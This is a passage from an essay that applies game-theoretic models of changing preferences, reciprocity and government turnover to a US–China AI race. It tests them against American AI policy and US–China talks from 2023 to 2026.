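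No study has measured how fast *B* or *A* changes in a real rivalry, and the step of 1 per round is invented. With a step of 0.2, joint restraint would take more than five rounds to become an equilibrium, and AGI might have arrived by then.

### Preferences that spread

In other models, each player's preferences stay fixed, but some preferences become more common than others. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari developed one such method, the indirect evolutionary approach, in 1992. Its players choose rationally, given what they want, rather than copying one another's strategies as in the evolutionary models of AI races discussed earlier. Players who do well in material terms become more numerous, so their preferences spread.

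Suppose some leaders are purely materialistic and others are cooperative, meaning they feel a loss of 0.5 if they accelerate against a rival who holds back. The material payoffs are those in the first row of the table above. If everyone can see which type a rival is, two cooperative leaders can hold back and get 6 each, while every other pair accelerates and gets 4.6 each. Cooperative leaders never do worse than materialists and sometimes do better, so their preferences spread.

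If leaders can't see a rival's type, the result reverses. A cooperative leader will hold back only if at least 84 percent of leaders are cooperative. Above that level, materialists exploit the cooperative leaders and earn more, so materialism spreads until cooperative leaders stop holding back. Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved in 2001 that when preferences are hidden, the only stable outcomes are generally those that purely materialistic players could reach.

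Openness about intentions could therefore affect which preferences survive, as well as whether an agreement holds today. But this approach requires many players and many rounds, in which unsuccessful players disappear or imitate successful ones. It describes investors choosing which labs to fund much better than it describes two governments in a single race.

Preferences can also spread by upbringing. Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier (2001) modelled parents who try to pass on their own values. If a parent fails, the child picks up the values of a random member of the wider population. The same mechanism could operate in a lab where senior staff train new ones. Suppose 20 percent of senior staff are cautious and pass on their caution directly 60 percent of the time, while the others pass on their attitude 30 percent of the time. About 25 percent of the new staff will then be cautious.

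In Bisin and Verdier's model, parents try harder to pass on their values when those values are rare, because their children are less likely to pick them up elsewhere. Small minorities therefore tend to persist, and a lab that worked like this would stay divided between cautious and ambitious staff. Caution could spread this way even if it lost the lab money, which is impossible in Güth's approach. Both processes are slow, however. A government may change its values over a generation, while most of the modelled AI races end within years.

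### Returning kindness and hostility

Reciprocity works much faster. Matthew Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, modelled players who want to help those who treat them kindly and hurt those who do not. A player's payoff is its material payoff plus

(the other player's kindness) × (1 + its own kindness)

An action is kind if it gives the other player more than the midpoint of what that player could have received. In the RAND example with *B* at 2 and *c* at 1.4, a country whose rival holds back can give that rival a payoff of 6 by holding back or 3 by accelerating. The midpoint is 4.5. Rabin divides the distance from the midpoint by the range, so holding back has a kindness of 0.5 and accelerating has a kindness of −0.5.

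If both countries hold back, each gets 6 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 6.75. A country that accelerates against a restrained rival gets 6.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.45. The material payoffs are still those of a prisoner's dilemma, but joint restraint is now an equilibrium. Reciprocity also makes a race harder to leave. When the rival accelerates, the advantage of accelerating too rises from 1.6 to 2.1, because the country also wants to punish its rival.

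The desire to return kindness matters less as the stakes grow. If every material payoff were ten times as large, a country would gain 2 by accelerating alone, while that desire would still be worth only 0.5. Rabin intended this because people give up small sums for fairness more readily than large ones. This suggests that goodwill may help with minor agreements but is unlikely to decide a race whose winner expects to dominate the world.

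In Rabin's model, a player also gets no credit for a kind act if it had no other choice. If the United States believes that China is moving slowly only for lack of chips, it has no reason to feel grateful for China's restraint. Export controls could therefore slow a rival but also remove its opportunity to earn trust.

### When the government changes

A country's payoffs can change suddenly if voters or a party replace its leaders. A modeller can represent this as a change in the weights given to factions, or as a new player. No individual's preferences have changed, but a rival still has to plan for the successor.

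Suppose two governments both put *c* at 2 and would both keep an agreement to pause. Suppose also that leaving the pause takes so long that whichever country is slower to restart will lose the race. If country 2 might soon have a new government that puts *c* at 1, country 1 should join only if it thinks the chance of that change is below 20 percent. At 30 percent it would refuse, even though the two present governments want the same thing and believe each other. Making the pause quicker to leave would make country 1 more willing to join, because it would be at less risk if the new government broke the agreement.

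A government that expects to lose office can also try to constrain its successor. Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson (1989) showed that a conservative government that expects a free-spending successor may run up debt to limit what the successor can spend. Similarly, a cautious government might sign a treaty that is hard to leave, and an ambitious one might commit the country to building data centres that its successor could not easily cancel.

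### What American policy shows

American policy on AI safety changed direction several times between 2023 and 2026, so it can be used to test these explanations. In October 2023 President Biden signed an order that required developers to share safety test results with the government, and the government set up its own AI safety institute soon afterwards. Roussel and colleagues keep the loss from catastrophe fixed during play and cite such steps as evidence that its value is rising, an approach close to Frieden's.

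But President Trump rescinded the order in one of his first acts in January 2025. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that in December 2025 he signed another order, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If the steps taken in 2023 show that the perceived cost was rising, Trump's actions should show that it was falling.

The change of government explains the reversal more simply than a gradual shift in what the country wanted, which would hardly have taken effect within days of an inauguration. The two presidents also seem to have agreed about the value of winning, since Abiri notes that Biden insisted in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead in AI. They may have differed over the danger or over how much rules slow companies down, but we can't tell which from policy alone.

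Trump appeared to soften on AI regulation in late 2026, a shift that a change of government can't explain. In September, he dismissed calls for guardrails and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", as CBS News reported in *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). He also called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. In November, after Republican losses in the midterm elections, he told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

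Trump's stated reasons don't suggest a new belief about the danger. According to Lautier, when the interviewer mentioned industry leaders who see a 10 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity, Trump replied that the risk was less real than people claimed and could be managed. His reasons don't suggest a new preference either, because he said in the same interview that whoever wins the race wins.

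But his circumstances had changed. His party had lost seats, and he said he would work with Democrats on safeguards. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed to another factor in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, saying that Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more leeway to approve talks with China. The RAND example can represent this if a leading country would win 80 percent of the time at equal pace and 90 percent if it accelerated alone. Acceleration would then gain it only 0.8, compared with 1.6 in an even race. A country that puts *c* at 1 would race if it were level but could agree to hold back if it were ahead, even though its preferences and its beliefs about the danger were the same.

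The talks with China are also consistent with unchanged preferences. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The dialogue, which the American side calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Someone who had estimated Trump's payoffs from his speeches would not have expected this agreement.

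Neither country agreed to slow its AI development. An incident channel could help one government assure the other that a hacking attempt by a runaway AI agent was not a deliberate attack. Two countries would want such a channel as much in a prisoner's dilemma as in a coordination game, so the agreement is poor evidence about which game they are playing.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that this would not affect the two countries' competition (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department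 had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University, told China's state-run Global Times that the midterms had not altered Trump's basic approach to China (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

The record up to November 2026 therefore gives a modeller no strong reason to assume that either government's preferences changed. It doesn't refute Wendt, who could reply that interests change through repeated meetings and that a few months is too short to see it. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and expected to meet again in December. Better evidence of a change would be either government giving something up, for example by accepting a limit on its own largest training runs when it did not feel safely ahead.

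At least one belief, about how much China restrains its AI companies, could matter in the meantime. Trump has said repeatedly that China has no guardrails, whereas Abiri describes rules that require Chinese companies to register their algorithms and undergo security assessments. Those rules mostly concern public services and political content, so they may do little to limit a race to AGI. But in a coordination game, a government that underestimates its rival's restraint may race for that reason alone, and better information could correct the mistake without changing either side's preferences.

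### Reporting results for a range of payoffs

A modeller can often avoid the dispute by reporting which conclusions hold for every plausible set of payoffs. Roussel and colleagues partly do this by mapping their four worlds across different catastrophe costs and capability gaps. The table does the same for the RAND example, with *A* at 10 and *x* at 0.3.

| | *B* = 2 | *B* = 3 | *B* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
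| *c* = 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *c* = 1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma | Borderline | Coordination game |
| *c* = 2 | Coordination game | Coordination game | Coordination game |

If *c* is below 1.2 or above 1.6, changing *B* within this range does not change which game the countries are playing. A modeller with good evidence that *c* is about 1 or about 2 can therefore treat *B* as fixed, even if it varies in reality.

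In all nine cells, joint racing is an equilibrium without a fine, a fine above 0.6 makes joint restraint an equilibrium, and a fine above 1.6 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. A regulator that could impose the larger fine wouldn't need to know whether the countries' preferences were changing, or whether a change in *c* came from a new belief or a new preference.

This method is easier than modelling changing preferences because it requires no theory of why they change, but it does require a defensible range for each payoff that varies. If *A* might be as high as 20, the two fines rise to 2.6 and 3.6. If every payoff can vary widely, very few conclusions hold across the whole range.

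A range also leaves out the order of events. The middle row contains both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game, but the table doesn't show that two rounds of restraint could move the countries from one to the other. If *B* rises with experience, a regulator relying only on the range might keep a fine for years after the countries stopped needing it, or reject a short pause that would have made a longer one possible.
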